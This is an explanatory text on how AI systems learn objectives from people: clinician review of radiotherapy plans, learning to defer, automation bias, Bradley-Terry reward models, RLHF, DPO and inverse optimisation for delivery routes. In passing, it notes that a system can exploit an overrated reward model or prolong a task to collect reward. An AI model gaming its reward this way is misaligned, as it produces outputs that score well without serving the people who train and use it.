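Results also depend on who trains the program. In the car task, programs trained by the five best trainers did better than the automatic methods, while those trained by the five worst did somewhat worse than one of those methods. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes the same problem with GUIDE, a newer method that learns from live human scores, and adds that people's standards shift over time. *Pref-GUIDE* therefore turns scores from a short stretch of time into comparisons. If someone scores one action 6 and another 8 a few seconds later, the program records only that they preferred the second. GUIDE also trains a reward model on the person's scores, so learning can continue after the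 person leaves.

### Approving or changing a proposed decision

In radiotherapy, planners use a written objective, but clinicians decide whether the result is good enough. A treatment plan has to give a tumour enough radiation while sparing the organs around it. Planning software divides the body into small volumes and searches for machine settings that minimise a weighted sum of penalties. A simple version is

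$$F(d) = w_T\sum_{i \in T}(d_i - p)^2 + w_O\sum_{i \in O}\max(0,\, d_i - m)^2$$

Here $d_i$ is the dose in volume $i$, $p$ is the prescribed dose for the tumour $T$, and $m$ is the limit for a nearby organ $O$. The weights $w_T$ and $w_O$ set how much each kind of error counts. Suppose one plan has a tumour penalty of 4 and an organ penalty of 10, and another has a penalty of 6 for each. With equal weights, the second plan has the lower total, 12 against 14. If the planner triples the tumour weight, the first has the lower total, 22 against 24.

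It is hard to say in advance which weights will suit a particular patient. The planner tries some, looks at a map of the resulting dose, changes the weights and runs the search again until a clinician accepts the plan. The formula makes it possible to search a huge number of settings, and the planner can use the clinician's judgement to correct the weights without anyone having to state the right tradeoff.

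Automated systems now do much of the planner's work, often with models trained on earlier plans. In *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*, three doctors each reviewed an automated and a manual plan for each of 20 patients. They approved the automated plan in 58 of 60 reviews and the manual plan in 55. They also scored the plans on a separate scale, and called the automated plan "unacceptable" in 4 of 60 reviews and the manual plan in 12. If both counts cover the same 60 reviews, the doctors must have approved a manual plan and also called it unacceptable in at least seven of them, since 55 and 12 add up to 67.

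The standard for an acceptable plan also varies between studies. *Semi‐automated hippocampal avoidance whole‐brain radiotherapy planning* counts a plan as clinically acceptable if it scores at least 3 out of 5, where a 3 means the plan still needs minor edits.

Clinicians can agree that a plan is usable without agreeing that it is the best one. In *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer*, two oncologists compared automated and manual plans in 16 cases. All of the automated plans were acceptable for clinical use, but one oncologist preferred the automated plan in about two thirds of cases and the other in just over a third. They gave the same answer in 11 of the 16. A system that only had to produce acceptable plans could satisfy both oncologists, but one that had to produce the preferred plan would need to take into account which oncologist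 the plan was for.

It is less clear how much people's changes add. *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use* covers 78 throat cancer plans that a program proposed and planners then adjusted by hand. All the final plans met the acceptability criteria, and the adjustments raised the share of patients whose plans met every clinical goal. But the adjustments reduced the estimated risk of complications by an amount probably too small to matter clinically. The program's first proposal may have been enough for many patients.

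### Taking the cases a system hands over

Approving every decision takes a lot of time. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one. Judging them all takes about 83 hours, which would require more than ten people working eight-hour days. If the system hands over only the 5 percent it is least certain about, one person can judge those 500 decisions in about 4 hours.

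The simplest way to do this is a confidence threshold. The system gives each possible answer a probability, and a person decides whenever the highest probability is below a set level. This misses mistakes that the system makes with high confidence. If the system would get 200 of the 10,000 decisions wrong, and 120 of those are among the 500 it hands over, the other 80 mistakes go through. A person could also check a random 1 percent of the remaining 9,500 decisions in about 48 minutes, but on average they would find fewer than one of the 80. Over several weeks, such checks would show how often the system is confidently wrong, although most mistakes would still get through.

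A threshold also ignores whether the person would do any better. Learning to defer takes this into account by including the expert's decisions in the cost function, as *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) explains. Let $h(x)$ be the system's answer, $g(x)$ the person's answer, $y$ the right answer and $c$ the cost of asking. The cost of a decision is

$$\text{cost}(x) = \begin{cases}\mathbf{1}[h(x) \neq y] & \text{if the system decides}\\ \mathbf{1}[g(x) \neq y] + c & \text{if the person decides}\end{cases}$$

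where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The best policy is to hand over a case when the system's chance of being wrong is greater than the person's chance plus $c$. Suppose $c$ is 0.05. If the system is 70 percent likely to be right and the person 60 percent, the system should keep the case. If the system is 85 percent likely to be right and the person 99 percent, it should hand the case over. A confidence threshold of 80 percent would get both of these the wrong way round.

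*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a method of this sort on everyday images, using real people's labels to simulate three experts. The paper compares it with a simpler system that hands an image to a randomly chosen expert whenever the system's confidence is below 0.5. The learned method sent images to experts who were substantially more accurate on them.

Learning to defer helps more when there is an independent way to find out who was right, such as a biopsy result, than when the person's own verdict is the standard. If a newspaper defines a good front page as one that its picture editor approves, the editor is never wrong, and the rule turns back into a confidence threshold (95 percent if $c$ is 0.05). A designer could also divide the work by task and leave people the tasks whose criteria they find hardest to state.

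Handing a whole case to an expert can waste information the system has. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this with a task in which the system has one feature of each case and the expert has another. If each feature is a coin toss and the right answer depends on both, there are four equally likely answers. Either the system or the expert alone can narrow them down to two, and so is right half the time. Passing cases from one to the other leaves accuracy at 50 percent, while combining their information raises it to 100. In such tasks, the system should get the missing feature from the expert and combine it with its own.

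### Tired, inconsistent and compliant reviewers

The 4-hour estimate assumes that people judge the last case as well as the first. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts who change over time, and cites another 2026 method that allows for fatigue. Fatigue can change whether a case should go to a person. Suppose a reviewer gets 5 percent of cases wrong in the morning and 15 percent late in the afternoon, and the penalty for asking is 0.05, as before. A case on which the system has a 15 percent chance of being wrong should go to the reviewer in the morning but stay with the system in the afternoon. To apply this rule, somebody has to keep measuring the reviewer's accuracy, which again requires cases with known answers.

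Asking people to choose between options instead of scoring them reduces inconsistency. Li and colleagues point out that people find it hard to turn a preference into a number, use rating scales differently and are strongly influenced by what they have just seen. Comparisons avoid some of these problems, but they don't help when two people want different things, as the oncologists did.

People may also approve whatever the system proposes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by giving 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82 percent to 46 percent. So a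 high approval rate can mean that the proposals are good, that the reviewers have stopped checking, or that the proposals only look right.

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the system's. This is especially useful for cases the system hands over, because its suggestions are most likely to be wrong there. But it takes more time than approving a proposal, and it isn't practical when the answer is a whole radiotherapy plan. In studies of such plans, researchers can hide where each plan came from, as in *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy*. In daily use, a manager could slip in proposals with known mistakes and count how many the reviewers catch. Twenty a day would take ten minutes at 30 seconds each. Reviewers who know about the test may also become more careful.

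These measures make human judgement more reliable but do little to reduce the time it takes. The time matters most in training, when a system may produce millions of outputs that need scoring. Judging a million of them at 30 seconds each would take over 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Developers therefore often collect people's judgements on a small sample and use them to train a reward model, which scores the rest.

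## How is an objective learned from comparisons?

To train a reward model, developers usually show people two outputs at a time, ask which is better, and adjust the model until its scores predict their answers. The model can only stand in for people if it can also accurately score outputs they have never seen.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

People use rating scales differently, so averaging several editors' scores mixes differences between photographs with differences between editors. A score may therefore not tell a developer more than a choice does, even though it also shows how much better one photograph is than another.

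Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same fifteen experts score 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and compare them in pairs, judging five qualities such as brushwork and composition. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. The gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities such as "artistic conception". The experts made 45,900 comparisons and gave only 3,750 scores, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when Zhao and colleagues used equal numbers of each.

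In *TrustRoboReward* (2026), reward models for robots also matched human judgements better when they compared two attempts at a task than when they scored each attempt separately. For the best small model, the correlation with human judgements was 0.55 for comparisons and 0.42 for separate scores.

Comparing also takes less skill than demonstrating. Someone who cannot steer a robot with a dozen joints can still tell which of its two attempts at walking went better.

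### The Bradley-Terry model

Developers usually turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Preferential Bayesian optimisation uses the same formula for one person's hidden values. Let $x$ be a request or situation, $y_1$ and $y_2$ two possible outputs, and $r(x,y)$ the score that the reward model gives an output. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first output is

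$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If the scores are 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance is 73 percent. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the chance that the model gave to the person's actual choice. With $y_w$ for the output the person chose and $y_l$ for the other, it is

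$$L = -\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first output and 1.31 if they chose the second. Gradient descent widens the gap between the scores if they chose the first and narrows it if they chose the second. The size of each push is the probability the model gave to the other choice, so it is 0.27 for the expected choice and 0.73 for the unexpected one. If 73 of 100 people choose the first output, the 73 small pushes balance the 27 large ones and the gap stays at 1.

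In the original model, every item has its own score. A reward model is usually a neural network that calculates the score from the output, so it can score outputs that nobody has compared.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives an example of how much one comparison can rule out. A robot has to cross a room with a rug in it, and its reward is a weighted sum of three things: staying off the rug, keeping the rug clean and reaching the goal. If a person who never makes mistakes prefers a route around the rug to one across it, the robot can discard every set of weights that makes walking on the rug a good thing, which is half of the possibilities. But both routes end at the goal, so the robot can't learn from this comparison whether the goal matters.

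### Learning while the system acts

People can't compare good attempts at a task until the system can produce some. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) therefore trains the system and the reward model at the same time. The system acts, at first more or less at random. A person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better, or that they are equally good. The reward model learns from all the answers so far, and scores a clip by adding up the rewards it predicts for each moment. The system then uses reinforcement learning to increase its predicted reward, which changes its behaviour and supplies new clips to compare.

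The best-known result of this kind is a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward function. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to flip, land upright and do it again using 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in less than an hour. For tasks that already had a written reward, they hid it from the system and mostly used contractors, who took three to five seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the real reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons.

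Collecting comparisons repeatedly was important. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, the reward model missed part of the task. In the table-tennis game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies.

People's answers can also reflect useful beliefs about how to reach a goal. In the driving game Enduro, a system exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the game's score. The contractors favoured any progress towards overtaking, and a system trained on their choices did better than one trained on the score with the same learning algorithm. However, Marklund and colleagues warn that mixing such beliefs into a reward can also mislead a system.

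Comparisons convey information slowly, however. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, so 900 answers carry at most 900 bits. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, put the rate at a few hundred bits an hour. They first had a person play each game and trained the system to imitate the person, then used comparisons (mostly simulated ones) to improve it. This typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that require long exploration, a system that learned from comparisons alone made no progress because none of its behaviour was worth preferring.

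### A readable reward for flying a jet

Experienced pilots can recognise good flying but cannot always explain what makes it good. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) developed a way to learn such a judgement from comparisons between simulated flights and present it as readable rules. Engineers helped them choose 30 features, such as altitude, roll and distance from another aircraft, to describe each moment of a flight.

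No pilots took part in the experiments. Programs with hidden formulas stood in for them, so that the researchers could check what the method recovered. In one task, a jet had to chase another that was flying erratically. The hidden formula was

$$R = -\left(|\text{dist} - 20| + 10\,\text{los} + 5\,\text{roll} + 100\,[\text{alt} < 50]\right)$$

"dist" is the distance between the jets, "los" is how far the other jet is from straight ahead, "roll" is how far the pursuing jet tilts sideways, and the last bracket is 1 below an altitude of 50 and 0 otherwise. A moment below that altitude lowers the total as much as being 100 units too far away. The learning program was given only which of two flights had the higher total, not the formula itself.

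The program first used the Bradley-Terry model to give every flight a score. It then searched for rules, such as "altitude below 50", that divided the moments in the flights into groups. The reward for a group was the average score of the flights that passed through it, weighted by the time each spent there. The program kept adding whichever rule most reduced the number of wrongly predicted choices, then removed rules that contributed little.

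The best set of rules for the chase, learned from 1,000 choices among 200 flights, sorted moments into 17 groups. The rules used all four features in the hidden formula, but also some that played no part in it. They captured the altitude limit of 50, and a system trained on them broke that limit in only 8 of 500 flights. They did not capture the ideal distance of 20, since the smallest distance in any rule was 43.3.

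Readable rules led to somewhat worse flying than neural networks did. Bewley and colleagues scored performance on a scale where 0 is flying as well as a system trained on the hidden formula, and 1 is flying at random. Across the three tasks, the typical score was between 0.04 and 0.12 for rules and between −0.03 and 0.01 for neural networks. But anyone can trace the rules back to the choices behind them. For example, 49 of the choices were between a flight that went below the altitude limit and one that stayed above it in similar conditions, and the low flight was rejected every time. An instructor could use the rules to show a trainee when a flight went wrong.

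The method also tolerated errors, and its performance fell markedly only when more than about 20 percent of the answers were wrong. But the hidden formulas used only features from the engineers' list. A real pilot may respond to something not on the list, and no set of rules built from its 30 features could then fully capture the pilot's judgement.

### Choosing what to ask

Comparing a crash with a smooth landing teaches the reward model very little. One way to find more useful comparisons is to train several reward models on different samples of the answers and ask about the pairs on which they disagree. Christiano and colleagues did this with three models, but on some tasks it gave worse results than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found that it was no better than random choice and slowed training. Neural networks often estimate their own uncertainty poorly, and several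 networks trained on similar data can give the same wrong answer.

Another problem is that the most useful question may be about something the system has never done. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which a train driver can turn onto another track to avoid hitting people. Usually the other track is empty or has more people on it. In those cases, someone who wants to minimise deaths will make the same choice as someone who refuses to cause a death by acting. To find out which rule a person follows, the system has to ask about the rare case in which turning would kill some people but save more.

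Their method generates such cases. It first learns from earlier experience how the world responds to actions, and then invents four kinds of behaviour to ask about:

- behaviour on which several reward models disagree
- behaviour that the reward model scores highly, in case the high score is a mistake
- behaviour that it scores very low, to collect examples of danger
- behaviour unlike anything people have already judged

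The method can also favour realistic behaviour, so that the questions make sense to the person answering. In the experiments, simulated users labelled each moment as good, neutral or unsafe rather than comparing pairs, but Reddy and colleagues note that the method could also use comparisons.

In one test, the system trained in a corner near its goal but later had to start from the opposite corner, with a trap in its way. Systems trained only on questions about what they had done in training never learned about the trap, and they failed 75 percent of the time. A system trained on questions about invented situations learned to recognise the trap without entering it and was never caught. The researchers had designed this test to favour questions about unvisited places. In a car-racing game, where training and test conditions were alike, asking only realistic questions worked best. The system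 also needs some experience to learn how the world works, and it may run into real danger while gathering that experience.

Choosing which comparisons to ask for is easier when the set of items to rank is fixed. Zhao and colleagues had their experts compare only half of the possible pairs of paintings. In a test of this approach, half the pairs gave nearly the same ranking as all of them, with a correlation of 0.986.

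### What comparisons leave undetermined

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 predict the same choices as 1.2 and 0.2, so the choices don't determine where zero is. Developers have to set it, for example by making the scores add up to zero, as in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026). The zero point doesn't matter when the only task is to pick the best of several photographs. But when an editor picks the better of two dull photographs, the model can't learn from that choice whether either belongs on the front page. The zero point also matters if a robot can decide how long a task lasts. Adding 1 to the reward at every step leaves all comparisons between equally long clips unchanged, but it rewards the robot for prolonging the task indefinitely.

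A few scores can supply the missing scale. Zhao and colleagues took the paintings whose scores the experts agreed on and used them as fixed points for the comparisons. Two methods of calculating scores from the comparisons then differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.28 without the fixed points.

Comparisons must also link the items. If editors compare portraits only with portraits and landscapes only with landscapes, the result is two separate scales. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) gives the general condition that a chain of comparisons has to connect every item to every other.

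How strongly people prefer something is harder to infer. A single choice shows only which option someone prefers, so the model estimates strength from how often people make the same choice. If 73 percent choose one photograph over another, the gap between their scores is 1, and if 95 percent do, it is about 3. This assumes that people are less consistent when they care less, which isn't always true. Nearly every editor might prefer the slightly sharper of two copies of one picture, but editors might split evenly over two pictures that would make very different front pages. The model would give the sharper copy a much higher score than the other copy, and give the two different pictures equal scores. *ResponseRank* (2025) tries to improve the estimates by using additional information to rank comparisons by strength of preference.

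Reliability causes a similar confusion. Jeon and colleagues use a version of the formula that multiplies the score difference by a number that is higher for more reliable judges. If that number is 3 and the scores differ by 1, the judge picks the higher-scoring option 95 percent of the time. A developer can't tell from the choices alone whether a judge is careful and has a mild preference or is careless and has a strong one.

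Sometimes no set of scores fits the comparisons. Suppose 70 percent of editors prefer photograph A to B, 70 percent prefer B to C, and 70 percent prefer C to A. This can happen if the editors care about different things. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three photographs the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, however many editors answer. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training generally leads to the closest fit the formula allows, with the most weight on the pairs that appear most often. In their simulation with about 131,000 comparisons, the predicted chances were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the data followed the formula and 6.6 when they did not.

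Comparisons also provide little information about cases unlike those people saw. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on general requests to a chatbot. The model trained on the same kind of requests was 82 percent accurate, while two models trained mainly on comparisons about safety were 74 and 75 percent accurate. Another reward model supplied the answers counted as correct, so these figures measure how well training carries over between kinds of request, not how well the models agree with people.

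### Training language models

OpenAI used the same approach to turn GPT-3, which continued whatever text it was given, into a model that followed instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps. In the first, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the model learned to imitate them. In the second, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each request, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs, so ranking collects comparisons quickly. But pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and the reward model learned well only when the researchers processed all the pairs from a ranking together.

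The last step was reinforcement learning. This is now the standard meaning of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although the backflip robot learned by it too. If $\pi$ is the language model being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy from before this step, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

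The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is a penalty that grows as those answers differ more from the earlier copy's, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to the ones people compared, so the penalty limits how far training can change the language model's answers to raise their scores.

In 85 percent of comparisons, contractors preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-3's. They even preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues note that the result reflects the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them.

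Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It starts from a known solution to the problem above. For any reward $r$, the best possible language model is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

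This model takes the earlier copy's probabilities and raises them for answers with a high reward. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it would be very expensive to calculate because it covers every possible answer. But the equation also works in reverse, giving the reward for which a particular language model would be the best one:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

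The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same request. $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels out. What remains is a loss that developers can calculate from the language model's own probabilities:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is the probability the language model now assigns to the answer $y$, divided by the probability the earlier copy assigns to it, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the predicted chance of the person's choice is 50 percent and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the other, the predicted chance rises to 67 percent and the loss falls to 0.41.

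In tests on summarising, dialogue and controlling the sentiment of text, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning and was much simpler to run. It still relies on the Bradley-Terry model, so it makes the same assumptions about what people's choices mean. It usually learns from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas the system in the backflip experiment kept producing new behaviour for people to judge.

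### How accurate reward models are

The contractors in the OpenAI study agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. The reward models predicted a contractor's choices with 72.4 percent accuracy if they had learned from that contractor's answers, and 69.6 percent if they had not. They were about as good at predicting a contractor's choice as another contractor was. As with measures of image similarity, a model that always predicted the majority's choice could do better, in this case with up to about 84 percent accuracy.

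Recent results depend heavily on the reward model and the test. *DualEval* (2026) compares two reward models on pairs of chatbot answers where a person had picked a clear winner. A public model chose the same winner in 57 percent of the coding pairs and 71 percent of the mathematics pairs, and a proprietary model did so in 74 and 88 percent. *WildReward* (2026) lists two models that score 90 and 94 percent on RewardBench, a widely used test, but only 61 and 64 percent on a set of human preferences. A model that scores high on one test can therefore still be poor at predicting what people will choose. Models also score about 20 points lower on average on *RewardBench 2* (2025), which uses new requests written by people, than on the original.

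Low accuracy may come from the judgements as well as the model. In *AttuneBench* (2026), three people compared chatbots' replies in emotional conversations, and pairs of raters agreed only 57.6 percent of the time on average, when chance would give about 50. If other people disagree as much as these three, no model could predict an individual's choice more than about 70 percent of the time without knowing who was choosing. Knowing something about the person should help, but in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests predictions of individual users' preferences, no model reached 76 percent accuracy in any field.

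People also disagree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines two datasets in which people scored AI answers, and finds that the typical rater often gave clearly different scores in similar cases. Standard training treats such differences as random noise around a fixed preference, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out. If the noise is random, collecting more ratings will average it out. But if raters judge differently when tired or upset, and many work in the same conditions, the model will also learn the effects of those conditions from the additional ratings.

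A reward model that predicts new comparisons well may still be a poor training objective, because a system trained to raise its score can find outputs that the reward model overrates. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) cites several studies that recommend also testing how good the resulting systems are. A newspaper, for example, would have editors judge the front pages that the trained system produces, as well as check whether the reward model agrees with their choices between old pages.

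## Can an objective be recovered from decisions people have already made?

Comparing outputs takes people's time, but many organisations already have records of past decisions. A newspaper has its old front pages, and a delivery company has the routes its drivers took. Inverse optimisation assumes that these decisions were the best available, or close to it, and looks for a cost function under which that is true. Inverse reinforcement learning does the same for sequences of decisions, though it usually looks for a reward, which is a cost with the sign reversed. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) traces the idea to Rudolf Kálmán in 1964.

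### Working out what a turn costs

Suppose a driver dislikes turning across oncoming traffic and chooses routes to minimise distance plus a fixed penalty of $t$ km for such a turn. One morning the driver takes a 12 km route without the turn over a 10 km route with it, so $12 \le 10 + t$ and $t$ is at least 2. Another day the driver takes a 15 km route with the turn over an 18 km route without it, so $15 + t \le 18$ and $t$ is at most 3. The driver may never have put a number on this dislike, but a routing program can now use a value between 2 and 3 to choose between roads the driver has never seen.

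People are rarely so consistent. If the driver later takes 10 km with the turn over 11 km without it, that implies the turn costs at most 1 km, which contradicts the first choice. The thesis *Learning Drivers' Preferences in Delivery Route Planning* (van Beek, 2022) distinguishes classical inverse optimisation, which assumes that some cost function fits every decision exactly, from data-driven inverse optimisation, which looks for the closest fit.

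One way to measure the fit is to add up how much more each choice cost than the cheapest option. If $t$ is 2.5, the first two choices were the cheapest and the third cost 1.5 too much, for a total of 1.5. If $t$ is 1.5, the first and third choices each cost 0.5 too much, for a total of 1. This is the lowest possible total, and every value of $t$ between 1 and 2 gives it. The third choice has therefore moved the estimate from between 2 and 3 to between 1 and 2.

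In general, let $s_i$ be a situation, $X(s_i)$ the options it allows and $\hat{x}_i$ the option the person took. The cost function $F_\theta$ has adjustable weights $\theta$, such as the cost of a turn or of each road in a city. Inverse optimisation looks for the weights that minimise the average excess cost over $N$ decisions:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[F_\theta(s_i,\hat{x}_i) - \min_{x \in X(s_i)} F_\theta(s_i,x)\right]$$

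The bracket is zero when the person chose the option with the lowest objective value. Minimising the difference between the predicted and real decisions would be more direct, but Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* that this quickly takes too much computation as the number of decisions grows. In inverse reinforcement learning, the corresponding condition is that the person's policy $\pi_E$ earns at least as much total reward as any other policy, $J(\pi_E) \ge J(\pi)$.

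### The Amazon routing challenge

In March 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, a competition to predict the routes of experienced delivery drivers. Amazon's software already planned routes, but drivers often changed them because they knew where to park, which roads were hard to navigate and which stops went well together. The organizers asked for programs that would capture this tacit knowledge.

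*2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which cover 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers took in and around five American cities in 2018. Competitors received 6,112 of them to learn from, with an average of 148 stops each. Amazon had labelled 2,718 of these as high quality, 3,292 as medium and 102 as low, using measures of driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity. The other 3,072 routes, all high quality, were for testing. For each one, a program received the stops and had to put them in the driver's order.

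The score compares the driver's order $A$ with the program's order $B$:

$$\text{score}(A,B) = \text{SD}(A,B) \cdot \frac{\text{ERP}_{\text{norm}}(A,B)}{\text{ERP}_e(A,B)}$$

SD (sequence deviation) measures how much the two orders differ, regardless of distance. The fraction is the average penalty, based on travel times, for each edit needed to turn one order into the other. Swapping two neighbouring houses therefore adds less to the score than swapping two distant ones. A perfect match scores 0. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (Cook, Held and Helsgaun, 2021) reports that random orders scored 0.915 on average on 1,107 of the high-quality training routes.

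Cook and colleagues, who won the $100,000 first prize, started from the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of stops. They found that the shortest tours predicted drivers' routes poorly, largely because of Amazon's zones. Each stop has a zone label such as A-2.1D, and a typical route covers about 20 zones with seven stops in each. Drivers usually finish one zone before starting the next. The table uses figures from the winners' web page, JPT Optimization's *Amazon Zone Sticker*, to show how much of the difference between the shortest tours and the drivers' routes the zones explain on the same 1,107 routes.

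| Route | Average travel time (minutes) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest tour | 181 | 0.0703 |
| Shortest tour that finishes each zone before the next | 187 | 0.0487 |
| The same, with zones in the driver's order | 195 | 0.0051 |
| Driver's own route | 204 | 0 |

A program that predicted the order of the zones would therefore score very well even if it got the order of houses within them wrong. To predict the zone order, the winners' program found the past route from the same depot that had the most zones in common with the new one, and favoured the same order. It also used patterns in the zone labels. For example, a driver might visit A-2.1D, A-2.2D and A-2.3D, then come back through A-2.3C, A-2.2C and A-2.1C. The program penalised tours that broke these patterns. It then repeatedly made small changes to a tour, keeping those that shortened it without raising the total penalty. It scored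 0.0248 in the final, well ahead of the second and third teams, which scored 0.0353 and 0.0391.

The winners had written down rules they found in the data. Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, instead tried to learn drivers' costs. They treated each zone as a single point and set the initial cost of each link from one zone to another to the straight-line distance. For each past route, their program used the current costs to find a low-cost tour and compared it with the driver's. It then lowered the cost of links that only the driver had used and raised the cost of links that only the program had used. After five passes through all the routes, it used the learned costs to choose an order of zones for each test route, and an ordinary route planner arranged the stops within that order.

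A standard version of inverse optimisation scored 0.0535, which would have placed 11th in the competition. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues then added three penalties based on patterns that they and some competitors had noticed in the zone labels. The penalties discouraged leaving a group of related zones early, leaving a larger group early, and moving between zones with very different labels. These penalties and an adapted learning algorithm improved the score to 0.0302. That ranks second against the 48 models that had qualified for the final, although the researchers did this work after the contest. This is good evidence that learned costs can help to predict routes, but people had supplied some of the most useful information.

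Holani and colleagues tried to have the program choose such rules itself. They gave it several possible ways of grouping zones, and it learned how much to reward staying within each kind of group. Planning by distance alone scored 0.063. Adding either the rules or learned costs for individual links lowered the score to 0.057, and adding both lowered it to 0.053. The costs alone did not reproduce the drivers' habit of finishing one group before starting another. Routes planned without the rules crossed between the larger groups 24 to 32 percent more often than the drivers' routes did.

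Recovering an objective from past routes is difficult partly because many links never appear in them. *A Contextual Framework for Learning Routing Experiences in Last-mile Delivery* (Sun and Arslan, 2024) shows this with a method that sets each link's weight by how often drivers had used it. The method scored 0.037 on the routes it had learned from but 0.058 on others, where lower is better. Using hand-written rules for links that drivers had never taken improved the score on the other routes to 0.030.

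A program can also predict routes without recovering an objective. In *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict the next zone from the previous ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. They did not assume that drivers were minimising anything, and their model scored 0.0374, better than standard inverse optimisation.

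### Whether the predicted routes are better

A low score means that a program's routes resemble those of drivers whose work Amazon rated highly. This gives some reason to expect the routes to be practical. But the competition did not test them on the road, so it could not show whether they would lead to faster deliveries, fewer failed ones or happier drivers.

Late deliveries show that a better score does not always mean a better route. Some customers had specified a time window, and drivers missed 647 of these windows on the 1,107 routes in the table. When Cook and colleagues added a penalty for lateness to the most accurate version of their program, its score worsened from 0.0199 to 0.0215. Customers might well prefer the version with the worse score. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) similarly objects that the competition left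 out cost, which companies want to keep low.

Some of what the programs learned may also have come from Amazon's planning software rather than the drivers. The drivers had started from routes the software suggested, and Amazon did not release those suggestions, so Cook and colleagues couldn't tell how much their program had learned from the drivers' decisions and how much from the software.

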